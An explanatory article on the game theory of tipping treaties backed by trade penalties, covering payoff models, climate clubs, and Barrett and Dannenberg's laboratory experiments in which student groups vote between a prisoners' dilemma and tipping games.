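# Experimental tests of tipping treaties backed by trade restrictions

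## How a trade penalty can make joining a treaty worthwhile

A tipping treaty is an international agreement that penalizes countries outside it, usually by restricting trade with them, so that once enough countries have joined, every remaining country does better by joining too. Economists have studied such treaties mainly for environmental problems, especially climate change, where a country can benefit from other countries' efforts without making any of its own. An agreement on artificial intelligence that withheld advanced computer chips from outsiders would work the same way. Scott Barrett of Columbia University and Astrid Dannenberg of the University of Kassel tested the idea in two experiments, published in 2017 and 2022, in which groups of five students played for money. An example with five imaginary countries can explain the game theory behind both experiments.

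### Five countries without a penalty

A public good, such as a stable climate, benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. In *The Free Rider Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cullity gives the conditions under which free riding becomes a problem for a group: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member gives up more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one member's decision has little effect on what the rest do.

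Suppose each of the five countries has 5 units of money and can either keep them all or spend them all on the public good. Each contribution gives 2 units to every country, including the contributor. The five countries together receive 10 units, but the contributor gets back only 2 of the 5 it spent, so it would be 3 units better off not contributing.

If k other countries contribute, a country ends up with 2(k + 1) if it also contributes and 5 + 2k if it keeps its money, so keeping the money leaves it 3 better off whatever k is. Each country has 5 when nobody contributes and 10 when all five do. A country that keeps its money while the other four contribute has 13. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) use these payoffs for the climate half of their game in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, the working paper behind the later experiment.

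This is a prisoners' dilemma: each player does best by not contributing, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all contributed. The only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own, is for nobody to contribute. A partial agreement has the same problem. If three players contributed, each would get 6, more than the 5 they would get with no agreement, but any one of them could get 9 by withdrawing.

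Within a country, a government can deter free riding with a fine. A fine of 4 on every free rider would make contributing the best choice regardless of what others did. No authority can impose such a fine on countries. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) traces this difficulty to the 1648 Treaty of Westphalia and the principle of sovereignty, under which an agreement binds a country only if that country consents. Treaty members do, however, control their own trade with non-members.

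### The same countries with a penalty

Suppose each treaty member restricts trade with each outsider, and each restriction lowers the outsider's payoff by 1. The total penalty for staying out then grows with the number of members. Suppose also, for now, that the restrictions don't reduce the members' own payoffs and that outsiders don't retaliate. The table shows one country's payoff for each number of other countries that join and contribute, including a case in which each restriction lowers the outsider's payoff by 2.

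| Other countries that join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join and contribute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Stay out, no penalty | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Stay out, penalty of 1 per member | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Stay out, penalty of 2 per member | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a penalty of 1, a country does better by staying out if no other country joins (5 versus 2), but by joining if all four others join (10 versus 9). So "nobody joins" and "everybody joins" are both Nash equilibria. Economists call a game in which contributing is worthwhile only if enough others contribute a tipping game. The tipping point is the number of other participants above which joining is better than staying out. Here it is 3, where both choices give a payoff of 8. With a penalty of 2 it falls to 1.5, so two other members are enough to make joining worthwhile.

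In general, suppose a contribution costs c and returns b to the contributor, and each member imposes a penalty p on each outsider. If k other countries are members, a country gains by joining when p × k is greater than c − b. The tipping point is therefore (c − b)/p members, or 3/p in the example. A country faces at most four other members, so if the penalty is less than 0.75 per member, the prisoners' dilemma remains and no country joins.

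When every country joins, there are no outsiders to penalize. Trade is unrestricted and each country gets 10, the same as under full cooperation without the threat. Barrett makes the general point in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that sanctions that work well never have to be used.

The size of the penalty changes how risky it is to aim for the better equilibrium, but not what either equilibrium is worth (5 or 10 each). A government that doesn't know what the other four will do might treat each as equally likely to join or stay out, and so expect two to join on average. With a penalty of 2 per member, its expected payoff is then 6 from joining and 5 from staying out, so joining is better. With a penalty of 1, joining still yields 6 but staying out yields 7. The choice with the higher expected payoff under these odds is called risk-dominant. In the example, joining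 is risk-dominant when the tipping point is below 2, half the number of other countries, and staying out is risk-dominant when it is above 2. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015) make the same comparison, 6 against 5, for the easier of the two tipping games they gave their students in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, the working paper of the earlier experiment.

A cautious government can have a good reason to stay out of a treaty that would benefit it if everyone joined. Suppose the penalty is 1 and two countries join while three stay out. The two members get 4 each, less than the 5 they would get with no treaty. The outsiders get 7 each and have no reason to join. This is a coordination failure, in which some players contribute under the tipping rules but too few to bring in the rest. If the outsiders retaliate with their own restrictions, the tipping point rises and the failure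 becomes more likely.

A tipping game is easy to confuse with a threshold public good because both have a critical number, but only in a tipping game does the incentive to free ride disappear above that number, so that the countries still outside want to join. Suppose five countries can build a lighthouse if three of them pay 5 each, and the lighthouse is worth 8 to every country. The three that pay end up with 8 each, and the other two, which keep their 5, end up with 13. A fourth payment would add nothing, so neither of them wants to make one. In their classroom experiment, *Cooperation Versus Free-Riding in a Threshold Public Goods Setting*, Marks, Lehr and Brastow (2003) describe such a design as one that creates several equilibria while keeping the incentive to free ride.

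### From hockey helmets to climate clubs

Later work on tipping treaties uses a diagram from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1973 paper, *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. The paper opens with ice hockey players who went without helmets because the other players did, though one told *Newsweek* that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Schelling studied either-or choices in which a person's payoff depends only on how many others choose each way. His graph has a line for the payoff from each choice, plotted against the number of others who cooperate. In a prisoners' dilemma, the line for the selfish choice is always higher. If the cooperative line starts lower and ends higher, the lines cross at a tipping point. There are then two equilibria, one where everyone chooses selfishly and one where everyone cooperates.

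Schelling thought the difference affected what a group has to organize. People in a prisoners' dilemma need coercion or an enforceable contract, because each always has a reason to defect. People stuck at the worse of two equilibria may need only to switch together, after which nobody has a reason to go back. He also observed that the two situations can differ only in the number of people involved. In the table, with a penalty of 1 per member, three countries on their own would still be in a prisoners' dilemma, because a country facing two members gets 7 outside the treaty and 6 inside. It takes at least five countries for joining to become the better choice.

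A treaty can deliberately move the payoff lines, which in many of Schelling's examples are set by the situation. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of trade sanctions may sustain full cooperation in supplying a public good, without trade being restricted in the end, provided the treaty also has a minimum participation clause. This clause sets an entry-into-force threshold, the number of parties that must sign before the treaty binds any of them. Suppose the five countries write a threshold of four into the treaty with a penalty of 1. A country that signs alongside only one or two others loses nothing, because the treaty never takes effect. If four sign, the fifth gets 10 by joining and 9 by staying out. The clause rules out the outcome in which two early members are left with 4 each.

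That result depends on the threat being credible. Restricting trade usually hurts the country that does it as well as the target, so an outsider may doubt that the members will go through with it. In his later article, Barrett argued that the threat was believable in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to non-members. He also noted that sanctions can turn joining into a coordination game, but supplying the public good remains a prisoners' dilemma. A member that could quietly skip its contribution without being treated as an outsider would still save 3. But he argued that a threat strong enough to keep a country from leaving altogether should also be strong enough to deter lesser breaches.

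The five countries in the table are identical, but when countries differ, a trade penalty can make one join a treaty that leaves it worse off. Suppose one of the five gets no benefit from the public good. With a penalty of 2 and four members, its payoff would be −3 outside the treaty and 0 inside, so it would join, and it would be 5 worse off than if nobody had proposed the treaty. Barrett held that sanctions are acceptable only against free riders, and that a treaty may therefore have to pay countries like this one. Differences between countries can also affect whether the penalty works. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in the damage they suffer. Depending on how unequal the groups were, the threat of an embargo stabilized an agreement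 that would otherwise have collapsed, or was unnecessary, or had no effect, or made matters worse.

Nordhaus brought the idea to a much wider audience. He first presented his "climate club" in 2012 at a conference of IIASA, an international research institute in Austria. He returned two years later to explain why the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had failed. "There were no penalties for dropping out," he said, according to IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014). Members of his club would each keep a minimum domestic price on carbon dioxide emissions, for example $25 a ton, using any policy they chose. They would also put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

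Without a tariff, ten identical countries acting alone in Nordhaus's simplest model would set carbon prices at a tenth of the efficient level. If they are free to form coalitions, they pair off, and the price rises only to a fifth of that level. Larger groups don't hold together, because each new member raises the price the group wants to charge, and so raises what a country saves by dropping out. Nordhaus calls this the small coalition paradox. Punishing defectors by polluting more doesn't change the payoffs of the underlying game, so he looked for an "external penalty" drawn from some other relationship between countries, and trade is the obvious candidate. His results depend on all countries agreeing beforehand not to retaliate against the club's tariffs, an assumption that Barrett and Dannenberg single out as critical.

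### Why test this in a laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg also objected to Nordhaus's use of a computer algorithm to find which countries would end up in the climate club. When the algorithm returns a full club, one can't tell whether joining was each country's best choice whatever the others did, or whether there were two equilibria and the algorithm happened to settle on the one with full membership. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to sign first, because in the second case joining is worthwhile only if enough others join too.

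Theory alone can't predict which equilibrium real people will reach, and history doesn't help much more, because governments negotiate a given treaty under one set of rules and nobody observes what they would have done about the same problem under another. Barrett and Dannenberg give this missing comparison as their reason for using laboratory experiments, where an experimenter can give twenty groups the same payoffs, change only the voting rule or the tipping point for twenty more, and compare the results. Decades of experiments have also found that, contrary to theory, many players contribute in a prisoners' dilemma, at least at first, so a group might reasonably hope to do without a penalty.

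Because the experimenter sets the payoffs, an experiment can't measure how much a real trade restriction would hurt, and students playing for a few euros don't answer to voters or exporters. But they can choose between an ordinary agreement and a tipping treaty, live with the result for several rounds, and then vote again, which governments rarely get to do.

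## The 2017 experiment on choosing a tipping treaty

The first of the two experiments gave undergraduates at the University of Magdeburg in Germany a choice between a prisoners' dilemma and a tipping game. Barrett and Dannenberg put 300 students into sixty groups of five, and each group played twenty rounds. In every round, each player handed in either a red card to contribute to the public good or a black card to keep the money. The players sat at computers, knew one another only by number, and stayed in the same group throughout. At the end they received 10 euro cents for every token earned.

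In forty of the groups, the players voted on whether to play the prisoners' dilemma or the tipping game. They voted before the first round and again after every five rounds, four times in all, and the whole group played the game that got at least three of the five votes. The instructions called these games "Game A" and "Game B", and did not mention countries, treaties or trade. After each vote the players could see how each of the others had voted, and after each round they could see who had contributed. The vote didn't oblige anyone to contribute (the 2022 experiment tested the effect of such a commitment). The other twenty groups had to try both games before they could vote.

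In the experiment's tipping game, a player who doesn't contribute gets nothing from the other players' contributions, and there is no tariff. Barrett and Dannenberg were thinking mainly of technical standards, such as the one for oil tankers, which a country may want to adopt once enough others have. But a trade penalty can produce the same payoffs. In the five-country example, each contribution was worth 2 to an outsider, so a penalty of 2 per member took away what the outsider gained. The easier of the experiment's two tipping games has the same numbers as that example.

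### The payoffs

The two tipping games are called B-10 and B-8, after what each player gets when everyone contributes. Each group could choose between the prisoners' dilemma and only one of the tipping games. The table shows a player's payoff in tokens for one round.

| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma: contribute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
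| Prisoners' dilemma: keep the money | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| B-10: contribute | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| B-10: keep the money | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B-8: contribute | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| B-8: keep the money | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In B-10, players can reach the best outcome available in the prisoners' dilemma, 10 tokens each. In B-8, they can reach only a second-best outcome, because contributors pay an extra 2 tokens. In the University of Warwick lecture *The Choice of Institutions to Solve Cooperation Problems*, Dannenberg (2019) gave examples of what this extra cost might stand for, including courts, monitoring, and technical standards that are easy to check but more expensive than they need to be.

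Suppose m other players contribute. A contributor's payoff is then b(m + 1) − c − d, and a non-contributor's is αm. As before, b is the return from a contribution and c is its cost. The new terms are d, the extra cost in the tipping game, and α, what a non-contributor gets from each contribution. (Every player also receives 5 tokens per round, so that nobody can lose money.) Contributing pays better when b(m + 1) − c − d is greater than αm, so the tipping point is

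(c + d − b)/(b − α).

In both tipping games, b is 2, c is 5 and α is 0. In B-10, d is 0 and the tipping point is (5 + 0 − 2)/2 = 1.5 other contributors. In B-8, d is 2 and the tipping point is (5 + 2 − 2)/2 = 2.5. A player therefore earns more by contributing only if at least two others contribute in B-10, or at least three in B-8.

A student who earned 10 tokens in every round would take home €20. Full contribution in B-8 would yield €16, and each member of a group in which nobody ever contributed would get €10.

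### Why the vote was difficult

Game theory seems to favor the tipping game in both cases, because only the tipping games have an equilibrium that gives each player more than 5. But for the same choice of cards, the prisoners' dilemma never pays less than the tipping game. Someone who plans to keep the money does at least as well in the prisoners' dilemma, and usually better. Compared with the prisoners' dilemma, someone who plans to contribute gets the same in B-10 and 2 tokens less in B-8. The tipping game is therefore better only if it changes what people do.

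It also reduces the payoffs from partial cooperation. If two of the five players contribute in the prisoners' dilemma, they get 4 tokens each and the other three get 9 each, for a total of 35. If two contribute in B-8, they get 2 each and the other three get 5 each, for a total of 19, which is less than the 25 the group would get if nobody contributed.

In B-10, contributing has the higher expected payoff for a player who believes each of the others has more than a 37.5% chance of contributing. In B-8, the threshold is 62.5%. A player in B-8 who gives each of the others an even chance of contributing can expect 4 tokens from contributing and 5 from keeping the money. Keeping the money is therefore risk-dominant in B-8, while contributing is risk-dominant in B-10.

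The public vote ought to help players coordinate on contributing. Voting for the tipping game makes sense only if a player expects the group to succeed at it, and a player who expects that should also contribute. Someone who voted against it and lost can therefore count on at least three contributors, which is above the tipping point in both versions, and should contribute too. After a three-to-two vote in B-8, the majority must also trust at least one of the outvoted players to follow this reasoning. Each member of the majority has only two allies, and a player with two other contributors earns 4 by contributing and 5 by keeping the money. Barrett and Dannenberg concede that all this takes "an unusual degree of sophistication".

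### How the groups voted

When players chose between the prisoners' dilemma and B-10, 57% voted for B-10 at the start and 91% did by the fourth vote. Eleven of the twenty groups chose B-10 immediately. The other nine began with the prisoners' dilemma, where contributions fell from 31% in the first round to 9% in the fifth, and all nine switched at the next vote. No group switched back. Contributions in B-10 averaged 99% in the first five rounds and about 100% after that.

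When the alternative was B-8, only 11% of players voted for it in the first vote, but 51% did in the fourth. (Barrett and Dannenberg give the first figure as 14 votes out of 100 in a footnote, but their reported average of 4.5 votes per group for the prisoners' dilemma is consistent with 11%.) All twenty groups began with the prisoners' dilemma, and ten never left it. Of the ten that tried B-8, two switched to it at the second vote, went back to the prisoners' dilemma at the third, and returned to B-8 at the fourth. Another chose B-8 at the third vote and dropped it at the fourth. The next table covers these twenty groups across the four votes, with contributions and payoffs averaged over the five rounds after each vote.

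| | Groups in the prisoners' dilemma | Contributions | Payoff | Groups in B-8 | Contributions | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | 20 | 39% | 7.0 | 0 | – | – |
| Second vote | 18 | 24% | 6.2 | 2 | 90% | 7.2 |
| Third vote | 16 | 26% | 6.3 | 4 | 90% | 7.1 |
| Fourth vote | 11 | 10% | 5.5 | 9 | 94% | 7.5 |

The students learned at about the same rate in both treatments, with around 36% switching from the prisoners' dilemma to the tipping game and staying there. More students favored the tipping game from the start when B-10 was on offer. In that treatment, 51% voted for the tipping game every time and 3% voted against it every time, compared with 7% and 38% when B-8 was on offer.

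Barrett and Dannenberg write that every group that chose the tipping game coordinated perfectly, and contributions had indeed reached the maximum by the end of each five-round block. But the B-8 groups lost some money before then, so their average payoff was 7.1 to 7.5 rather than 8. Their advantage over the groups in the prisoners' dilemma was only weakly significant after the second and third votes (p < 0.10). By the last five rounds the gap was clear, at 2 tokens a round, or €1 per player in total.

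These figures come from the 2015 working paper. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2019), a survey of 39 studies in which players could influence their own rules, describes the same results from the article published in 2017. Without the extra cost, about half the groups chose the tipping game at first, and all groups chose it from the second vote on. With the extra cost, every group started in the prisoners' dilemma, and half switched to the tipping game.

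Cost had a similar effect in another experiment covered by the survey, in which groups could choose a version of the public goods game that let them vote to exclude a member. The share of groups choosing this version rose from 30% to 96% when it was free and from 4% to 52% when it carried a fixed cost. However, the groups that paid for it didn't earn more than the others, so avoiding it was less of a mistake than avoiding B-8.

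### Disappointment and expectation

Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups were less likely to leave the prisoners' dilemma if they had done well in it, and that individual players were more likely to vote for it if they had earned more in it. In the groups that could choose B-8, contributions fell from 62% in the first round to 5% by the twentieth. The groups that resisted the decline for longest had the least reason to try something else. The estimate for groups is less certain than the one for individual earnings, because it rests on 54 decisions by twenty groups and the coefficient is only about 1.9 times its standard error.

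They call this force a "push". Players have to be disappointed with the prisoners' dilemma before they will consider an alternative that looks worse in theory. In this treatment, no group chose B-8 until it had played at least five rounds of the prisoners' dilemma. But eleven groups chose B-10 without first being disappointed, so the push seems necessary only when the tipping game means accepting a second-best outcome.

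The other force is a "pull", the expectation that enough people will contribute once the group has switched. Evidence for it comes from the first round after a group moved from the prisoners' dilemma to B-8, which happened twelve times. In that round, players who had voted for B-8 were significantly more likely to contribute than players who had voted against it, while how much they had contributed in the prisoners' dilemma made no detectable difference. In groups that stayed in the prisoners' dilemma, players' past contributions predicted their next one, but their votes did not.

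If a vote for B-8 signaled an intention to contribute, the outvoted players who held back made a mistake. They could see at least three votes for B-8, and a player who contributed along with three others earned 6 instead of the 5 from holding back. Some of them apparently didn't take a vote for the game as a promise to contribute, which may also be why they hadn't voted for it.

The players' accounts fit this explanation. In a questionnaire after the last round, 84% of those whose group had tried B-8 said they had "very much" expected their fellow players to contribute in it. Among those whose group had never tried it, 38% said so, hardly more than the 30% who had very much expected contributions in the prisoners' dilemma. These answers are weak evidence on their own, because people who had watched B-8 work would naturally remember having expected it to. The small difference that players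 who never tried B-8 saw between the two games is stronger evidence. After twenty rounds in which cooperation had mostly collapsed, 82% of these players said they would recommend the prisoners' dilemma to a new group.

When asked why, many said it was simply the better game. In a typical answer, one student blamed the people rather than the rules, wishing the newcomers "a more cooperative group than the one I had". Another student, whose group had played B-8, suggested the prisoners' dilemma for people you know and trust and the tipping game for strangers. Barrett and Dannenberg think this answer shows the better strategic understanding.

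The experimenters also looked for personal traits that might explain the votes. Before the experiment, the students stated their field of study, their number of semesters at university and their final school grade. They also played a guessing game, a common measure of how many steps ahead a person thinks, in which whoever guessed closest to two-thirds of the average guess won €10. None of these measures correlated significantly with the students' votes.

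### Groups that had to try both games first

To test whether groups avoided B-8 because they didn't know what would happen in it, Barrett and Dannenberg had the remaining twenty groups play five rounds of each game before voting. Ten groups started with the prisoners' dilemma and ten with B-8. All twenty then voted twice, with five rounds after each vote. The order of the games made no significant difference to how the groups voted, so Barrett and Dannenberg combined the two sets in a treatment they call Play-First.

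Fifteen of the twenty Play-First groups chose B-8 at least once, compared with two of twenty in the first two votes of the earlier treatment. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of experience, because the Play-First groups had already played ten rounds when they first voted. The difference is smaller at the same point in the session. After the final vote, thirteen Play-First groups were in B-8, compared with nine of the groups that had voted from the start. Play-First groups that chose B-8 also played it better, contributing 99% to 100% of the time and earning close to the maximum of 8.

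The other five groups failed to coordinate on contributing in their trial rounds of B-8, which never happened to a group that had voted for the tipping game. All five then chose the prisoners' dilemma at both votes and contributed only 8% of the time in it. They must have expected little cooperation in that game, which gave them a strong reason to leave it, but the tipping game didn't attract them because they had already seen it fail. The fifteen groups that had succeeded in the trial rounds all later chose B-8 at least once.

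Barrett and Dannenberg think the five groups probably failed because, without a vote, players had no signal of who intended to contribute. This is plausible, but unlike in the voting rounds, the experimenters had also imposed the game in the trial rounds. Dannenberg and Gallier call the effect of what people learn about each other from a vote an information effect, and the effect of having a say a democracy effect. Play-First removed both. A treatment in which players voted but a coin toss picked the game could have separated them.

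The five groups also did not use the vote to recover. Three votes for B-8 in any of these groups after the trial rounds should have been as good a signal as in any other group, whatever had happened before, but none of the five got three. This result is discouraging for tipping treaties because it suggests that launching one with too few committed members could do harm beyond the failed attempt itself. Governments that have seen one such treaty fail may not want to try another, even if the conditions for it have improved.

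Two Play-First groups voted for the prisoners' dilemma at the end even though they had coordinated in B-8, probably in the hope that everyone would keep contributing and earn 10 instead of 8. This hope had some basis, since groups that played the prisoners' dilemma straight after B-8 contributed 50% of the time, compared with 32% for groups that began with it. But contributions averaged only 9% to 16% among the groups that chose the prisoners' dilemma at the final vote, and nine of the ten students in the two Play-First groups later recommended B-8.

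### Would the remaining groups have gained by switching?

Barrett and Dannenberg describe the groups that stayed in the prisoners' dilemma as trapped, and say they would "almost certainly" have done better by switching. But the groups were self-selected. A group in which three people want to play the tipping game may be better at coordinating than one in which nobody does, so its success is weak evidence of how the second group would have fared.

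A partial answer comes from the outvoted players, who preferred the prisoners' dilemma, like most people in the groups that stayed with it, but had to play B-8 because their fellow players voted for it. After the fourth vote they earned an average of 7.3 tokens per round, while players who voted for the prisoners' dilemma and got it earned 5.6, a highly significant difference. The outvoted players also earned more after the second vote (7.4 against 6.3) and the third (7.1 against 6.4), but only two groups were playing B-8 after the second vote and four after the third, and neither difference was significant.

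A stricter comparison uses only groups that split three to two, where the vote might easily have gone the other way. After the fourth vote, supporters of the prisoners' dilemma earned 7.0 in the four groups where they narrowly lost and 5.4 in the seven where they narrowly won (p = 0.01). Among players who voted for the prisoners' dilemma both before and after their group switched, 75% earned more after the switch, though this result was only weakly significant (p = 0.06). Payoffs in the prisoners' dilemma were falling, so these players would probably have earned even less than before if their groups had not switched.

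But all of this evidence comes from groups in which at least three members wanted to switch. An outvoted player benefits from being grouped with optimists, and a group without a majority for B-8 has too few of them. Barrett and Dannenberg accept that some of the trapped groups might have failed at B-8, since pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling.

The best guide to what happens without such a majority is the trial rounds of Play-First, in which every group had to play B-8. A quarter of them failed. Groups that played B-8 second averaged 6.3 tokens, compared with 6.6 in their trial rounds of the prisoners' dilemma. Groups that played it first averaged 6.8, compared with 7.5. So imposing the tipping game on inexperienced groups without a vote did not make them better off on average.

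The groups that stayed in the prisoners' dilemma erred mainly by staying so long. The eleven still in it after the fourth vote earned 5.5, well below the 6.3 or 6.8 that B-8 yielded even with a quarter of groups failing, so switching by then would very likely have raised their earnings. After the second and third votes, when the prisoners' dilemma was yielding 6.2 and 6.3, the gain would have been small or uncertain. In the first five rounds, when it yielded 7.0, there may have been no gain.

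Barrett and Dannenberg seem to have become more careful on this point. In the working paper's abstract, they refer to "a mistaken and persistent tendency" to prefer the game with the higher potential payoff. In the published abstract, they no longer call the tendency mistaken, writing instead that many groups persistently chose the prisoners' dilemma "despite its strategic disadvantage" and that the groups that eventually chose the tipping game did better.

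### Voters who reject good rules

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster had been working on the same puzzle. In *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* (2018), they proposed that voters judge a new policy as if everyone would go on behaving as before. Such voters dislike a policy with a direct cost, even if it would change behavior enough to leave them better off. A student who compares the payoff table cell by cell and rejects B-8 is reasoning this way. Barrett and Dannenberg learned of the work only after running their own experiment, so neither study was designed to confirm the other.

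Dal Bó and colleagues had groups of six choose between a prisoners' dilemma and a modified game. Members then played the chosen game in pairs. The modified game lowered every payoff, but it lowered the payoffs from defecting more, so cooperating was the best choice whatever the other player did. As in B-8, full cooperation paid less than in the prisoners' dilemma. Dannenberg and Gallier report that only 46% of players across all treatments voted for the modified game, even though players cooperated in 94% to 98% of their choices in it, compared with 15% to 36% in the prisoners' dilemma.

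Most groups overcame this bias when they could vote again. In a treatment with a vote before each of five rounds, the share of groups choosing the modified game rose from 55% to 90%. When groups could choose B-8, the share that did so rose from zero to 45% over four votes. A likely reason for the difference is that voters considering B-8 had to trust at least three other people to contribute. In the modified game, cooperating was the best choice even if the other player defected, so voters only had to understand their own incentives. The experiments also differed in group size, how often people voted and whether they could see each other's votes, so the need for trust may not explain the whole gap.

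Removing the extra cost solves much of the problem, but perhaps only if people can vote more than once. In an earlier experiment by Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, groups of four could vote to fine anyone who defected against a cooperating partner. The fine made mutual cooperation an equilibrium at no cost to cooperators, much as in B-10. Just over half the players voted for it, close to the 57% who voted for B-10 at the start. Those groups voted only once, so nobody knows whether they would have changed their minds as quickly as the Magdeburg students.

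Policymakers may also be able to design a good policy so that it appeals to voters who don't think about how others will react. In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026), participants voted between an inefficient status quo and one of several reforms, all of which would have made them better off. Only 27.5% supported a reform resembling a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they do to others. Support rose to 41.7% when the reform also included "priority incentives", which make it attractive even to someone who misjudges how others will respond. A reform based on priority alone got 70%, and most of the increase came from participants prone to this misjudgment.

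## The model of trade penalties with and without retaliation

The five-country example assumed that restricting trade cost treaty members nothing and that outsiders didn't retaliate. In *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) studied linkage without relying on these assumptions. Linkage means making free trade with a country conditional on its contributing to the public good. They found that when outsiders can retaliate, linkage produces at best a tipping game in which staying out is the less risky choice.

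The 2019 working paper gives the details. Its notation differs from that of the earlier formulas. Here a, b, c and d are payoffs from trade, and α and β are payoffs from the public good.

### Tariffs between two countries

In the model, each pair of countries plays its own tariff game. From each trading partner, a country gets

- a if it imposes a tariff and the partner doesn't,
- b if neither does,
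- c if both do,
- d if only the partner does,

where a > b > c > d. Whatever the partner does, a country is better off with a tariff of its own, yet both prefer free trade to mutual tariffs. So trade is a prisoners' dilemma too, but one with only two players.

A country that buys enough of a good can gain from its own tariff because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep its business. Nordhaus counts this as a major advantage of tariffs over other penalties, which can hurt the country that imposes them. European sanctions on Russian energy companies, for instance, are likely to raise energy prices in Europe.

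Free trade can survive this dilemma because a country can punish a partner that breaks a deal by withdrawing free trade from that partner alone. Countries cannot withhold a stable climate from just one country. A trade agreement among five countries amounts to ten two-country deals. Suppose members trade freely with one another and all other trade faces tariffs. Each member then gets b from every other member and c from every nonmember, while a nonmember gets c from every other country. A country does better by joining once at least one other has joined, so they all join.

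The public good works as it did in the five-country example. A country that does not contribute keeps α (5 in the example), and each contribution gives every country β (2 in the example), so a country gains α − β, or 3, by free riding.

### Linkage without retaliation

Members of a linked treaty contribute to the public good, trade freely with one another and impose tariffs on outsiders. Outsiders don't contribute, and they trade freely among themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that tariffs are already low, so members gain more leverage by raising them on outsiders than by lowering them for each other.

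Suppose for now that outsiders never retaliate. If there are N countries and k of the others are members, a country gets

inside the treaty: β(k + 1) + bk + a(N − 1 − k)

outside the treaty: α + βk + b(N − 1 − k) + dk

A member gets a instead of b from each outsider, and an outsider gets d instead of b from each member. Subtracting one payoff from the other shows that joining is better when

(b − d)k + (a − b)(N − 1 − k) > α − β.

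The left side is the sum of what a country gains by avoiding tariffs when it joins and what it gains from the tariffs it can then impose. For the first country to join, k is zero, so it gains only from imposing tariffs, by (a − b)(N − 1). The last country to join gains only from avoiding tariffs, by (b − d)(N − 1). Comparing these two amounts with the gain from free riding gives four possible games.

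| Game | Imposing tariffs on all others, (a − b)(N − 1) | Avoiding tariffs from all others, (b − d)(N − 1) | Countries that join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma | Less than α − β | Less than α − β | None |
| Chicken | More than α − β | Less than α − β | Some |
| Coordination | Less than α − β | More than α − β | None or all |
| Cooperation | More than α − β | More than α − β | All |

The coordination game is a tipping game. The cooperation game has no tipping point because joining is the best choice whatever the others do.

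With five countries, each has four trading partners, so a free-riding gain of 3 is 0.75 per partner. The game depends on whether a − b and b − d are above or below 0.75. If a − b is 1 and b − d is 0.6, for example, the game is chicken and three countries join. But this case requires a tariff that benefits the country imposing it more than it hurts the target, and economists usually expect the opposite.

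If the benefit and the harm are equal, neither chicken nor coordination is possible. Nordhaus's estimates come close to this case. With a 2% tariff, the gains to each of his fifteen regions from being the club's only member add up to $98 billion a year, and the losses from being the only outsider add up to $102 billion. This suggests that some of his full clubs may be cooperation games, though the regions differ too much to be sure from the totals alone.

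In the coordination game, the tipping point is

[(α − β) − (a − b)(N − 1)] / [(b − d) − (a − b)].

If imposing a tariff brings no gain (a = b), this reduces to (α − β)/(b − d), the earlier formula for a fixed penalty per member.

Now let a = 1.5, b = 1, c = 0 and d = −0.5. Imposing tariffs on the other four countries is worth 2, less than the free-riding gain of 3. Avoiding tariffs from all four is worth 6, more than that gain, so this is a coordination game. The tipping point is (3 − 2)/(1.5 − 0.5) = 1. A country is indifferent between joining and staying out if one other has joined, and prefers to join if two or more have.

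Joining is also risk-dominant here, because a country that expects two of the other four to join gets 11 inside the treaty and 10 outside. In general, this holds when (α − β)/(a − d) is less than (N − 1)/2. (Barrett and Dannenberg's working paper has this inequality the wrong way round, as its own payoffs show.)

### Linkage with retaliation

If outsiders answer each tariff with one of their own, every member is in a trade war with every outsider, and each side gets c from the other. The payoffs become

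inside the treaty: β(k + 1) + bk + c(N − 1 − k)

outside the treaty: α + βk + b(N − 1 − k) + ck

Joining is now better when

(b − c) × [k − (N − 1 − k)] > α − β.

The term in square brackets is the number of members minus the number of outsiders among the other countries. A country that joins gets free trade with the members and a trade war with the outsiders, and a country that stays out gets the reverse. Setting the two sides equal and solving for k gives the tipping point:

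(N − 1)/2 + (α − β)/(2(b − c)).

In the example this is 4/2 + 3/2 = 3.5, so a country gains by joining only if all four others have joined. The next table shows the country's payoffs with retaliation, without retaliation, and when trade is free regardless of what countries do about the public good.

| Other countries that join or contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No linkage: contribute | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
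| No linkage: free ride | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Linkage without retaliation: join | 8 | 9.5 | 11 | 12.5 | 14 |
| Linkage without retaliation: stay out | 9 | 9.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 11 |
| Linkage with retaliation: join | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Linkage with retaliation: stay out | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

A country loses much more by joining first if the others can retaliate. Joining alone reduces its payoff from 9 to 8 if they can't retaliate and from 9 to 2 if they can.

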